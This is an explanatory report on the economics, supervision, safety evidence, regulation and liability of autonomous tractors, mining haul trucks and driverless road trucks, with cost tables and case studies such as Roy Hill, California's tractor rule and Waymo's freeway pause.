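Several manufacturers are preparing trucks of this kind. In May 2024, Volvo presented one with duplicate steering, braking, power and computing, designed to run on Aurora's system. Daimler Truck and its subsidiary Torc are developing an autonomous version of the Freightliner Cascadia, the best-selling heavy truck in North America, with first sales targeted for 2027. The software developer Plus has aimed for the same year with the truck group Traton, which owns International and Scania. Kodiak has taken a middle route: the engineering company Roush fits Kodiak's system to new trucks after they leave the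 manufacturer. The companies set these target dates themselves, and earlier targets in this industry have slipped.

Relying on autonomy built in at the factory delays its spread less in trucking than it would on farms. A large carrier could replace most of its fleet within one ownership cycle of a few years, and the small firms that buy its used trucks would get the autonomous hardware with them. But large carriers can't yet order an autonomous model in quantity, and replacing their trucks sooner wouldn't change that.

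### Cars and combines that improve after the sale

Some machines gain abilities through software after the owner has bought them. They combine the two kinds of autonomy, because the hardware is built in and the function is added later. Tesla's cars are the best-known example. From October 2016 the company fitted its new cars with cameras and a computer that it said would eventually allow them to drive themselves, and it has added driver-assistance features through internet updates. In December 2023, after a safety recall, it used an update to change the steering-assistance controls on about two million American cars. Replacing that many cars would have taken much longer. Lane centring had reached only 5 per cent of registered American vehicles nine years after carmakers first offered it.

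A software update can only use hardware the machine already has. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that owners who had paid for the self-driving package would need a new computer if their car had an older one. Tesla had promised in 2016 that the hardware was sufficient, and had already replaced one generation of computer for such customers. A manufacturer that installs sensors for a future function has to guess what that function will require, and the buyer pays for the sensors even if the guess is wrong.

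AgriNews reports that a farmer with a 2025 Deere combine can get the 2026 features, such as automatic turns at the end of a row, by updating the software, but automatic unloading into a moving grain cart requires an additional camera. AgWeb's *John Deere Details Model Year 2026 Updates* lists some features as exclusive to that year's models and others as upgrades for older ones.

Software updates help autonomy most on machines that already have the necessary sensors and electronic controls, such as Deere's autonomy-ready tractors. If Deere extends its system from tillage to planting, a tractor that already tills without a driver might need little more than new software and a compatible planter. Its owner would then spread the price of the cameras over more hours of driverless work.

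### How far back a kit can reach

A kit can be fitted only to a machine that can accept it, and old machines are the least likely to have electronic controls. The spread of kits therefore still depends partly on how quickly owners replace their machines. Judging by the farm censuses and later sales, tractors built since mid-2020 make up roughly 14 per cent of American farm tractors of 100 horsepower or more, and those built since 2014 about 30 per cent. These shares include every make, but Deere's kit and OutRun fit only a few model lines, so the share that could take either kit today is much smaller.

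Suppose every large tractor built from a certain year onwards could take an autonomy kit, and every owner bought one. At the current replacement rate, those tractors would make up half the stock about 21 years after that year. This would happen around 2046 if only tractors built from 2025 could be autonomous, about 2041 if a kit fitted tractors from mid-2020, and about 2035 if it fitted tractors from 2014. Retrofitting shortens the wait by as many years as the kit reaches back, but does not remove it. Half of the work would be autonomous sooner, since newer tractors work more hours.

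The age limit depends on more than engineering. AGCO's OutRun fits Deere's own 8R tractors from 2014, while Deere's kit starts with those from mid-2020. Yet Deere's handbook offers the fast data connection that it calls a building block of autonomy for 8R tractors back to 2011, and new electric seed units for planters back to 2005. Deere may have good reasons for its limit, since its kit uses different sensors and it has to stand behind the result. But Deere also sells new tractors, so a rival like AGCO has more to gain from keeping a ten-year-old Deere tractor useful. Testing costs also matter, because even Sabanto's quick 90 days per model makes sense only for models that many farmers own.

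Warranty concerns discourage farmers from adding autonomy kits mainly on newer machines. Deere gives its own kits a one-year warranty, but if another company's kit operates the brakes and steering, the tractor's manufacturer may blame that kit for a later failure. Farmers have less protection than car owners because the American law that stops a maker from requiring its own parts as a condition of warranty covers consumer products, and the Federal Trade Commission's interpretation excludes most farm machinery. A tractor from 2014 is usually out of warranty, so its owner has little cover to lose. Independent kit makers therefore have their best market among machines about ten years old, provided the controls are modern enough.

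Resale can favour a retrofit kit over built-in autonomy, because an owner who sells the tractor can keep the kit. PTx Trimble advertises in *Autonomous Retrofit Kit* that its kit can move from one tractor to another. If a farmer used the $40,000 kit from the earlier example for ten seasons on two tractors, instead of five on one, its yearly cost would fall from $9,240 to about $5,180, and the break-even wage at 500 hours, without fees, would fall from $23 to $13. This assumes that the computer is still worth using after ten years and that the next tractor is compatible.

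Installation takes a farmer little time compared with the years Roy Hill needed. Deere lets farmers fit the kit themselves, take the tractor to a dealer or have a mobile crew come to the farm. Servicing the system is harder, because a fault might come from the tractor, the kit, the implement or the connection, and each may have a different supplier. Buying everything from one maker avoids disputes over who is responsible, but a farmer with several brands of machinery would have to give up some of them.

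Falling sensor prices make both new autonomous machines and retrofit kits cheaper, but over time they favour kits. The spinning lidar units on early experimental self-driving cars cost about $75,000 each. By 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was offering a lidar for cars at around $200, though the two are not equivalent. Prices for sensors used in dusty fields or mines won't fall as far, because these sensors need tougher housings and sell in far smaller numbers. Buyers who expect cheaper and better sensors have a reason to put off buying a kit, but also a reason not to want sensors built into a tractor that may run for 30 years. A farmer can replace an outdated kit and keep the tractor, as farmers already do with guidance equipment.

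## What operators and sites do besides driving

An autonomy kit can steer a tractor, control its speed and raise its implement. Operators also do a lot of work besides driving, some of it outside the cab. Someone or something has to take over that work before the cab can stay empty for long.

| Job | Farm tractor | Haul truck | Road truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing faults | A seed row that has stopped planting | A soft tyre or a hot brake | A blown trailer tyre |
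| Clearing blockages | Straw wrapped round a harrow | Rock spilled on the road | Snow packed over the lights |
| Adjusting to conditions | Planting depth in dry soil | Speed on a wet ramp | Speed in fog |
| Refuelling | A fuel trailer at the field's edge | A service bay | A truck stop |
| Moving between jobs | A public road to the next field | The road to the workshop | Streets between highway and depot |
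| Loading | Seed, fertiliser, grain | Lining up beside the shovel | Checking the cargo and its papers |
| Dealing with strangers | A walker or a dog | A contractor's pickup | Police at a crash |

A large mine has separate crews for fuel, tyres and roads, so its truck operators do little besides drive. On a family farm, one person may do every task listed in the tractor column. Automating the driving therefore removes most of a truck operator's job but only part of a farmer's.

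### Planting and harvesting

The agricultural engineers Humpal and Baillie (2022, *Automation*) distinguish between a machine perceiving where it is in its surroundings and perceiving how well it is doing its task. Satellite guidance solved much of the first problem, but operators still handle much of the second by watching a monitor, listening for a change in noise, or getting out to look.

Suppose a planter needs more seed every four hours, and refilling takes half an hour. Once an hour, somebody also spends five minutes digging behind it to check the depth of the seed. The field is fifteen minutes' drive from the farmyard. If the tractor drives itself and the farmer goes home between jobs, the farmer spends 170 minutes of every four hours on four round trips, four checks and a refill, and saves 70 minutes. If sensors on the planter checked the depth reliably, the farmer would only need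 to come out once, for an hour, and would save 180 minutes. In this example, adding the sensors saves another 110 minutes, more than self-driving saves alone. A farmer with other work to do beside the field would lose less time to travel, but would still have to stay near the planter.

A combine operator has the same problem but more settings to adjust, including the height of the cutting head, the speed of the threshing drum, and the fan and sieves that separate grain from chaff. The right settings change with the crop's moisture. Humpal and Baillie describe a Case IH system that makes such adjustments automatically, and cameras from several manufacturers that help harvesters fill a trailer. These reduce the operator's work, but an operator still has to watch for stones, clear a jammed head and put out fires in the dry dust. Humpal and Baillie thought that by 2022 existing steering, turning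 and communication systems could already have driven a machine around a field alone. Manufacturers still required an operator because the machines could not recognise obstacles.

Autonomy is better suited to jobs that need few adjustments. Miller reports in *The Autonomy Riddle* that Sabanto, which converts mid-sized tractors, gets much of its business from turf farms that mow every two days. Its chief executive, Craig Rupp, cites a 15,000-acre operation that mows more than a million acres a year, or nearly 70 passes over the same ground. The start-up Monarch found a similar niche in dairies, where a tractor pushes feed back towards the cows through the night.

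Grain farmers have had less success. Taylor Nelson, who farms in Nebraska, told Miller that he had tested an autonomous tractor but had stopped waiting for one that suited his farm. He now recruits people who can diagnose faults in complicated machinery. Jared Billadeau in North Dakota once imagined a farm with only himself and the seeder, but has concluded that there is too much work besides running equipment.

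### How many machines one person can supervise

An autonomous tractor stops when it meets something it can't identify, and a person has to decide what happens next. The cost of supervision depends on how often that happens and how long each stop takes to resolve. With six minutes of help per machine hour, the figure in Strine and colleagues' likely case, a supervisor who resolves each stop by phone in one minute can handle six stops per machine hour. If each stop needs a 40-minute trip to the field, the tractor has to run for nearly seven hours between stops to stay within the same limit.

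If each machine needs six minutes of help an hour, ten machines would take up all of one supervisor's time. In practice the limit is lower, because several machines can need help at once.

Suppose that, on average, each machine stops once per hour of work and needs six minutes of help. Both times vary at random, and the calculation below assumes they follow exponential distributions, the usual choice for random breakdowns. A machine that stops while the supervisor is busy has to wait.

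| Machines per supervisor | Average wait for help | Machines working at any moment | Share of supervisor's time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 minutes | 4.4 | 44% |
| 8 | 7 minutes | 6.6 | 66% |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 7.9 | 79% |
| 15 | 27 minutes | 9.6 | 96% |

A supervisor with ten machines keeps fewer than eight of them working, and adding five more machines adds fewer than two working ones. The best number of machines per supervisor depends on what an idle machine costs. A mine would rather pay for a second supervisor than leave a $5 million truck waiting, while a farm could let a few small robots sit idle.

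If two supervisors share the supervision of 20 machines, the average wait falls from ten minutes to about six, because one can often take a call while the other is busy. This favours monitoring centres that serve many farms, like the ones Sabanto and Carbon Robotics run. But stops often have a common cause, such as dust, heavy rain or a lost signal, which can halt every machine in the district at once. A centre that copes easily with random stops may then be overwhelmed.

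### When the cab can be empty

Stops delay work, but a machine that fails to stop when it should can kill someone, so that kind of failure must be far rarer.

Large American trucks are involved in roughly one fatal crash for every 60 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless truck is no worse, a developer would need about three times that distance, 180 million miles, without a fatal crash. If each truck drove 225,000 miles a year, the pace Aurora has reported, 200 trucks would need four years, and after any major change to the software the earlier miles might no longer count. Developers therefore also rely on simulation, data on less serious but more frequent incidents, and analysis of what happens when each part fails.

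It is easier to prove that a machine can work alone when its job is narrow. Engineers call the conditions in which a machine may work alone its operational design domain. Humpal and Baillie note that Deere limited this domain for its first autonomous tractor to chisel ploughing on large American grain farms, with the farmer supervising by smartphone. The system did not have to handle oncoming traffic or judge whether seed was at the right depth.

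Mistakes in ploughing are also easy to fix, since a tractor can go back for a strip it missed. But if one row of a sixteen-row corn planter blocks for a day and nobody notices, 12.5 of the day's 200 acres go unplanted. At 200 bushels an acre and $4 a bushel, the lost corn is worth $10,000, although the neighbouring plants will make up some of it by growing larger. The farmer may not discover the gap until the rest of the field comes up, perhaps too late to replant at full yield.

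An unattended machine can repeat a mistake for hours before anyone looks, while a phone user can discard an app's bad answer. The same fault may also affect every machine running that software, whereas a tired operator affects only one machine.

### Rebuilding a mine around driverless trucks

Much of a driverless machine's safety depends on the site around it. When the Australian mine Roy Hill converted 78 haul trucks to run without drivers, its other investments included work on the communications network and changes to more than 200 other vehicles.

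A mine first needs a radio network, which each truck uses to send its position to a central computer and receive its route and permission to proceed. A truck that loses contact has to stop, so a gap in coverage can block a haul road. As mining changes the shape of the pit, crews keep moving radio masts to fill new gaps.

The trucks follow a digital map of the roads, loading areas and dumps. Whenever a bulldozer extends a dump or closes a ramp, someone has to update the map before trucks drive there. Road crews' work changes too, because the trucks keep to almost exactly the same line and can wear ruts in the road, whereas human drivers naturally vary their path.

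The central computer controls traffic by assigning each truck the stretch of road ahead and keeping other trucks out until it has passed. People drive graders, water carts and pickups on the same roads, so these vehicles need equipment that reports their positions, and their drivers need training in where they may go and how close they may come to the trucks. In August 2014 an autonomous truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it, and the two collided. Two drivers approaching the same junction could have signalled or radioed each other.

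Much of this spending is the same for ten trucks as for a hundred, so it favours large sites. If, for illustration, the network, maps and control room cost $30 million, that comes to $385,000 per truck at Roy Hill and $3 million per truck at a site with ten. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives figures of roughly 30 sites and 1,700 vehicles for the Chinese company CiDi, an average of more than 50 vehicles per site.

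A farmer has fewer machines over which to spread the cost of a private network, and relies on public mobile coverage that is often poor. The industry report that FarmingUK covered therefore calls for machines that process information on board and keep working safely when the connection drops, which moves the cost from the site to the tractor.

### Time to full output, jobs and safety

Roy Hill's output gives some idea of how long a site takes to reach full speed. Its driverless trucks moved about 17 million tonnes of rock a month between October 2025 and January 2026, and about 20 million a month from then until November, going by the latest total in The Construction Index, though the totals are rounded. Some rise was to be expected, since 18 of the 78 trucks were not yet in autonomous service in October 2025. Output was still growing more than four years after continuous autonomous running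 began, which is a long time to pay for a network and a control room before every truck is running autonomously.

If it takes four people to keep one post filled through all shifts and holidays, 78 crewed trucks need 312 drivers. After automation, one supervisor for every ten trucks makes eight posts, or 32 people. The mine would lose a net 280 driving and supervising jobs and gain a smaller number in mapping, network maintenance and sensor repair. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) reports that Australian mine operators are redefining roles and retraining workers. Retraining works best when a mine is expanding or converts its trucks slowly, because drivers can then move into new or vacated posts. A remote town with one mine may still lose wages, particularly if the control room is in a distant city.

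Rupp, who sells the system, says that his farm customers use autonomy to take on more land and want to keep their workers. His claim makes sense for farms that already struggle to hire, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if many farms tried to expand at once, because others would have to give up the land.

The clearest safety gain from driverless trucks is that there is no driver to injure if a truck rolls over a dump edge or catches fire. Night-shift fatigue in the cab is also no longer a hazard. People who share the roads or repair the trucks are still at risk. Mining companies report large drops in near misses, which is plausible, but each company counts its own, and few publish enough detail to compare crewed and driverless trucks on similar roads.

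### Driverless tractors in California

A mine can keep strangers out, but farms and roads have workers and members of the public on them, and governments decide how much risk those people should bear. California's rule for tractors, the strictest in the United States, dates from the 1970s and requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls whenever it moves under its own power. Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers jumping off moving machines.

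The rule lets the operator leave the driving position, but they must stay within ten feet of the controls, see the machine's path and be able to stop it, and the machine may not exceed two miles an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A planter that normally runs at five miles an hour would take two and a half times as long at that speed and still need an operator nearby. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which sets the state's workplace safety rules, has recorded the enforcement agency's view that the rule covers self-driving tractors, though its wording doesn't mention them.

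According to Agri-Pulse, a later memo from the agency makes one exception for driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, which in effect limits them to empty fields. In Mendocino County, six robots of about 900 pounds each treat 200 acres of organic vineyard with ultraviolet light at night. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks the exception covers them, but by the end of August 2026 Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this, and a person in the field was still controlling the robots.

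Growers have twice asked for an exception. The board refused the first petition, from 2019, after Cal/OSHA found too little research on the safety of autonomous equipment. Monarch filed the second in December 2021, while it was testing its tractors under a temporary experimental permit. Agri-Pulse reported that several board members objected because the trial had left out farmworker unions. The board refused again in 2022 but told its staff to follow the trial. Monarch has since laid off its workforce. An advisory committee with manufacturers, growers and unions met three times, most recently in August 2025, but a year later the board had not begun to write a rule.

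Michael Miiller, who represented wine-grape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian farms and that existing law made it impossible to collect. That was a slight overstatement, since Monarch had permission for such a trial. But one company's trial was a fragile basis for a decision. A state that wants local evidence could license several trials, with workers' representatives helping to design them. Evidence from Midwestern grain fields would only partly answer the unions, because Californian vineyards and vegetable fields have many more people on foot.

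Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* reports that California's ban has kept farmers from using many types of autonomous equipment. That is probably true in the state's orchards and vineyards, where labour is a large part of costs. But the ban can't explain slow adoption in the country as a whole because, as Cal/OSHA notes, federal workplace rules have no equivalent. Grain farms in Indiana, for example, could run tractors with nobody in the cab, but mostly don't.

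Supervision rules can still decide whether autonomy is profitable. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, found that robots often cost more than conventional farming when the law requires constant on-site supervision. They also found cases where a farmer earns more by supervising closely even when the law doesn't require it. In those cases the law costs the farmer less than it seems to, because someone would have been in the field anyway.

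### Heavy trucks and public roads

The United States has no single rule on whether a heavy truck may travel with no one in the cab. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, describes how responsibility is divided. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the driving system as vehicle equipment and can investigate defects. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees the companies that run the trucks. States control licensing and traffic law, so a truck that is legal in Texas may not be legal in the next state.

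FMCSA's rules are written for a driver who has a licence, takes drug tests and rests. In 2018 the agency first asked for public comment on changing them. It had planned to publish a proposal in August 2026, but had not done so when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy on 3 September. The strategy does not itself change any rules. A bill that the Californian congressman Vince Fong introduced in 2025 would override state laws that require a person on board.

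The duty to set out warning triangles held up developers of driverless trucks for nearly two years. When a truck breaks down on a highway, its driver has ten minutes to set out triangles or similar devices, which an empty truck can't do. FMCSA (2024) refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora then used beacons under a temporary waiver and applied to use them for five years. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) opened that application to comment in April. Truck Driver News reports that the beacons had been on for nearly ten hours in total, without a crash. That is too short a time to prove much, since vehicles rarely hit a stopped truck with triangles out either, although Aurora also cited two studies in favour of beacons. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*,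 reports that FMCSA granted a five-year exemption in October. An association of owner-operators questioned its safety.

California banned heavy driverless vehicles until April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Companies must answer calls from police or firefighters within 30 seconds and start clearing their vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Remote staff need training and suitable licences.

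Operators can meet the mileage requirement fairly quickly. Ten trucks, each with one driver and covering the average annual distance, would reach 500,000 miles in about seven months. At the pace of Aurora's driverless trucks, they would need less than three months. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that only 100,000 of the miles have to be in California. A million miles is far too few to detect a raised risk of fatal crashes, so the evidence of safety has to come mostly from the safety case.

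California's ban caused the longer delay. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get test permits. The truck drivers' union is suing to stop the new rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

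The Cal/OSHA Standards Board points out that California's autonomous-vehicle rules cover public roads but not farm equipment on private land. A tractor that tills fields on both sides of a road would pass from one regulator to another and back. Manufacturers avoid the problem by designing their systems for the field. In the hybrid approach that FarmingUK describes, a person drives the tractor to the field, and it then works autonomously. This takes little labor on a farm with one block of land, but much more on a farm with 30 scattered fields, where someone has to come and drive it for every move.

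### Waymo and the freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo owns and maintains all its cars and had no old fleet or dealer network to hold it back, but a reliability problem still interrupted its freeway service. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after cars had driven on sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of 4,000 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the fault to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

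Freeway trips resumed in Phoenix on 29 July. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, after several entered another construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) also reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

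A system may be much safer than human drivers on an average mile and still handle one rare situation badly, because its training and testing covered the average mile far better. California's response was correspondingly narrow, and the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. A driverless road truck could not fall back on city streets, since it earns almost all its money on highways. If a state closed highways to it, the owner would have to put a driver back in the cab or leave the truck parked. That risk is one reason for buyers to wait, or to prefer trucks that still have a seat and a steering wheel.

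The first argument for rules is that the buyer saves the wages while other people, such as a farmworker in the next row or a family in the next lane, bear part of the danger without any say in the purchase. Competition also gives developers a reason to put machines on the road slightly too early, and a serious accident may then set back careful companies as well. But delay also harms people if the machines are in fact safer, and a rule that demands evidence while preventing its collection can last for decades out of inertia. Permits that widen in steps address both concerns better than a flat ban, provided that regulators publish what a developer has to show at each step.

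### Who pays for an accident

When a truck driver causes a crash, the injured person usually claims against the driver's employer. If the truck has no driver, the claim may be against the carrier, for poor maintenance or loading, or against the companies that built the truck and its driving system, for a defect. California's new rules let police send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation, but courts will have to decide who pays for injuries under ordinary law on negligence and defective products.

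Responsibility can be harder to assign on a farm. Suppose a tractor stops for an unclear shape in the crop and sends pictures to the farmer's phone. The farmer mistakes the shape for a weed and tells the tractor to go on, and it hits a sleeping worker. The farmer made the decision, but the manufacturer chose the camera and what the screen displayed, and a rival company may have supplied the kit that controlled the brakes. Humpal and Baillie describe an Australian code of practice, which grain growers and the machinery industry wrote together, that sets out the duties of users, dealers, service providers and manufacturers. Such a code can't bind an injured stranger, but courts and insurers can use it to judge each party's conduct.

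Uncertainty about liability is hardest on small owners. A mining company can negotiate with its supplier over who bears which risk and can absorb a large claim. A farmer with one autonomy kit has to accept the supplier's standard contract and hope that the farm's insurance covers a driverless machine.

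## Manufacturers, dealers and paying for use instead of owning

A supplier's contract also sets what the owner pays and who loses money if the technology is soon out of date. Those terms depend on how the supplier makes money. Machinery makers have long sold machines and then earned more from parts, repairs and loans. Autonomy gives them something new to charge for, but they may also sell fewer machines because of it.

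### How makers and dealers earn money

Deere's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American regulators, lists equipment sales of about $38.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, including spare parts. Machinery for large farms made up 45 per cent, construction and forestry machinery 29 per cent, and smaller tractors and mowers 26 per cent. Deere's separate lending business earned $219 million of the company's $1,379 million in net income in the third quarter of 2026, or about 16 per cent (Deere, 2026).

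A Precision Farming Dealer article puts makers' gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, at 20 to 35 per cent on machines and 65 to 85 per cent or higher on software and automated services. Margins on parts and service are higher than on machines, and dealers usually earn less on a machine than its maker does. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

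Deere sells its farm machinery in the United States and Canada through about 1,600 independent dealer locations. Most new sales lead to several trade-ins, because the buyer of each used machine often has an older one to trade. Deere's new sales therefore depend on demand for used machines, and the company gives dealers money towards holding and reselling trade-ins. In 2025 a glut of used machines that were nearly new reduced demand for Deere's new ones in North America.

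### What autonomy adds and takes away

Suppose a farm has four tractors that each work 500 hours a year, and three autonomous ones could do the same work by running longer days. When the farm renews its tractors, the maker sells three at $300,000 each instead of four and, at a 25 per cent margin, loses $75,000 of gross profit. If the farm pays a $10 software fee for each of its 2,000 driverless hours a year, and three-quarters of that is gross profit, the maker gains $15,000 a year and recovers the loss in five years. The maker may not lose tractor sales in the long run, since three tractors doing the work of four wear out sooner.

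The manufacturer gains only if the farm keeps paying. Deere warns investors that customers have taken up some of its precision technology and subscriptions more slowly than it expected, and that they may not understand the value of the subscriptions. Customers may also understand the value and find it too low to justify the fees. At the fees that Strine and colleagues thought likely, the Indiana grain farm did better with drivers.

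Makers have other reasons to go slowly. Deere's lending arm holds loans and leases secured on machines, so a sudden improvement that made recent tractors seem outdated would reduce the value of that collateral. It would also leave dealers with trade-ins that were hard to sell. But kits for older tractors support used prices, which helps farmers pay for new machines, so even a company that depends on new sales has a reason to sell kits.

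A maker whose software drives the tractor also takes on blame that used to fall on the driver. Dealers may do worse than makers. The dealer in this example loses its share of the fourth tractor's sale price, and it gets part of the software fee only if its contract with the maker provides for it.

### Four ways to supply autonomy

Deere develops autonomy itself, so one company is responsible for the tractor, the tillage tool and the software. Its dealers can order, install and service the kit. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* reports that the company advises starting with the times of year when labour is shortest. In its upgrade brochure for 2027, Deere still offers autonomy only for tillage and only in the United States, though the list of compatible tools has grown to eight. The system also draws on start-ups, since Deere bought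 the robotics companies Blue River Technology in 2017 and Bear Flag Robotics in 2021. Deere also runs a programme for working with young companies. The latest group, which Deere (2026) announced in February, includes TorqueAGI, which develops AI for robots.

A maker can instead buy a finished product. Deere partnered with GUSS, which makes a driverless orchard sprayer, before buying the whole company in autumn 2025. Precision Farming Dealer reports that the sprayers already work in hundreds of fields. Their job is easier to automate than most because the trees stay in place. In 2024 AGCO paid $2 billion for 85 per cent of the farm business of Trimble, a maker of positioning equipment, and formed PTx Trimble. By late 2026 PTx Trimble was selling the OutRun kit. *What an AI backlash could mean for the ag machinery market* (Daily, 2026) describes AGCO's retrofit business as a key pillar of its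 growth strategy.

Looser partnerships between manufacturers and autonomy companies can fade. CNH, which makes Case IH and New Holland tractors, showed an autonomous tractor at a farm show in 2016. Autonomous Solutions, whose mining affiliate later supplied the software for the trucks at Roy Hill, built the driving system. CNH has not shown the tractor in public since that year, according to Precision Farming Dealer.

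Applied Intuition, a Californian software company, supplies many makers at once. *Making a Billion Intelligent Machines* (Andreessen, Torenberg and Burger, 2026) reports that in 2017 the company's founders thought no single maker of self-driving cars would win more than a few per cent of the market, so all the others would need a common supplier. The company began with simulators for testing driving software and later added operating systems and the driving software. By 2025 its customers included 18 of the 20 largest carmakers outside China, and trucks using its technology were running without drivers in Japan. In July 2026 it launched Dana, a set of AI agents that help engineers develop and test autonomous machines, including old ones with twenty years of service left.

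Andreessen and colleagues work for a firm that has invested in Applied Intuition. Their customer count is a poor measure of autonomy, because a carmaker that buys a simulator counts as much as one that buys a driving system. They give no number for the trucks in Japan. The founders' argument also fits cars better than it fits large American tractors, a market in which regulators call Deere the dominant maker. If most farmers buy from one company that writes its own software, an independent supplier has fewer makers to sell to.

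Start-ups that sell directly to owners move faster and charge less, according to Precision Farming Dealer, but they lack factories and dealers. Tractors converted by Sabanto and Carbon Robotics are working in fields. Monarch, which built its own electric tractor, has laid off its workforce. Products can also be withdrawn when their maker has a large owner. One dealer told the trade magazine Farm Equipment that Raven took back its driverless grain cart after customers had shown quite a bit of interest in it.

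Precision Farming Dealer expects whoever controls the software to earn high margins on it, while Andreessen and colleagues expect the price of autonomy to fall towards zero in many settings. If the price does fall that far, owners gain most and manufacturers go back to earning their money on machinery. Manufacturers could delay that by designing tractors that accept only their own software, which is one reason farmers and regulators care about access to it.

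### Ways of paying, and who bears the risk

Autonomy hardware can go out of date quickly. Precision Farming Dealer claims that a $500 camera with AI can now do what took $100,000 of lidar (laser sensors) and other hardware five years ago. Not everyone agrees that cameras are enough, and OutRun and Waymo still use lidar. But a buyer who paid the old price would struggle to recover much of it by reselling the equipment. Who bears that loss depends on how the equipment is paid for.

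| Way of paying | What the user pays | Who loses if the technology is soon out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | The whole price at the start | The owner, through a lower resale price |
| Hardware plus a fee per hectare, mile or year | A lower price at the start, then the fee | The owner for the hardware, the supplier for the software |
| Lease | A fixed payment for some years | The user until the lease ends, then the leasing company |
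| Hired service | A price per job | The contractor |
| Fleet owned by the developer | A price per trip or load | The developer |

A supplier that charges a recurring fee has to keep improving its software or customers will stop paying. Unlike a yearly fee, a fee per hectare also falls in years when wet fields stop the work. Deere combines equipment sales with recurring fees. Its steering system comes with a two-year licence, which the owner can then renew each year. Its camera-guided sprayers treat bare fields at no extra charge, but spraying weeds among growing crops needs a renewable licence.

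A company that leases out a machine has to guess years ahead what it will be worth. Deere's leases run from under a year to seven years, usually with an option to buy at the end, so farmers can buy the tractors that have held their value and return the rest. Deere therefore warns of losses when used prices fall and more machines than expected come back. Leasing companies will probably charge more for technology that improves quickly, to cover this risk.

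Waymo owns its fleet, so it pays for each change of vehicle but can make the change when it chooses, without persuading thousands of owners. It carried its first driverless passengers in Chrysler minivans, retired those in 2023 in favour of an electric Jaguar, and then prepared a new van with 13 cameras instead of 29. Waymo also keeps all the data from its cars. However, owning the fleet ties up a lot of money, and Precision Farming Dealer blames the cost of the vehicles for Waymo's lack of profit. Carriers that buy their own trucks and subscribe to Aurora's driving system will take over much of this financial risk.

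### A small farm chooses between buying and hiring

Suppose a farmer with 500 acres tills each field twice a year at 10 acres an hour, which takes 100 hours. An operator costs $25 an hour, and fuel and repairs for the farm's old tractor cost $40 an hour. The farmer could buy the $40,000 kit from the earlier example, which needs 12 minutes of supervision an hour, or hire a contractor who brings an autonomous tractor and charges $10 an acre, which comes to $100 an hour. The table adds two larger farms.

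| Yearly cost of tillage | 100 hours | 250 hours | 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tractor with an operator | $6,500 | $16,250 | $32,500 |
| Own tractor with a kit that lasts five seasons | $13,740 | $20,490 | $31,740 |
| Own tractor with a kit that is obsolete after two seasons | $26,010 | $32,760 | $44,010 |
| Hired autonomous service | $10,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

For the small farm, hiring costs $3,740 a year less than buying a kit. If the contractor came late and the delay cost $10 an acre, it would have to affect 374 acres to cancel that saving. The kit becomes cheaper than the service at about 168 hours a year if it lasts five seasons, and at about 390 hours if it lasts only two. For a farmer who tills for 250 hours a year, buying is therefore cheaper if the kit lasts five seasons but not if it lasts two.

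Neither option is cheaper than an operator on the small farm. Hiring the service would make sense if an operator cost more than $60 an hour, or if the farm could do without the tractor. Keeping a tractor with a resale value of $60,000 costs about $9,000 a year, as in the earlier replacement example, so selling it would make the service the cheapest choice by far. But the farmer probably also needs the tractor to plant and haul grain, which a service that only tills can't do.

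The contractor's price has to cover the risk that the farmer avoids. If the contractor buys a $300,000 autonomous tractor and runs it for 1,000 hours a year over ten years, the tractor costs about $39 an hour to own at 5 per cent interest. If a better model makes it worthless after five years, the cost rises to about $69 an hour. A contractor who feared this might charge $130 an hour instead of $100. The small farm would then pay $13,000 a year, nearly as much as for a kit that lasts five seasons.

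### Does a service contract remove the ownership cycle?

Hiring moves the ownership cycle to another company. A farm can hire an autonomous tractor while its own stays in the shed, so service sellers' common claim that the customer no longer has to wait for an old machine to wear out is partly true. But the contractor still has to buy the machine, maintain it and eventually replace it.

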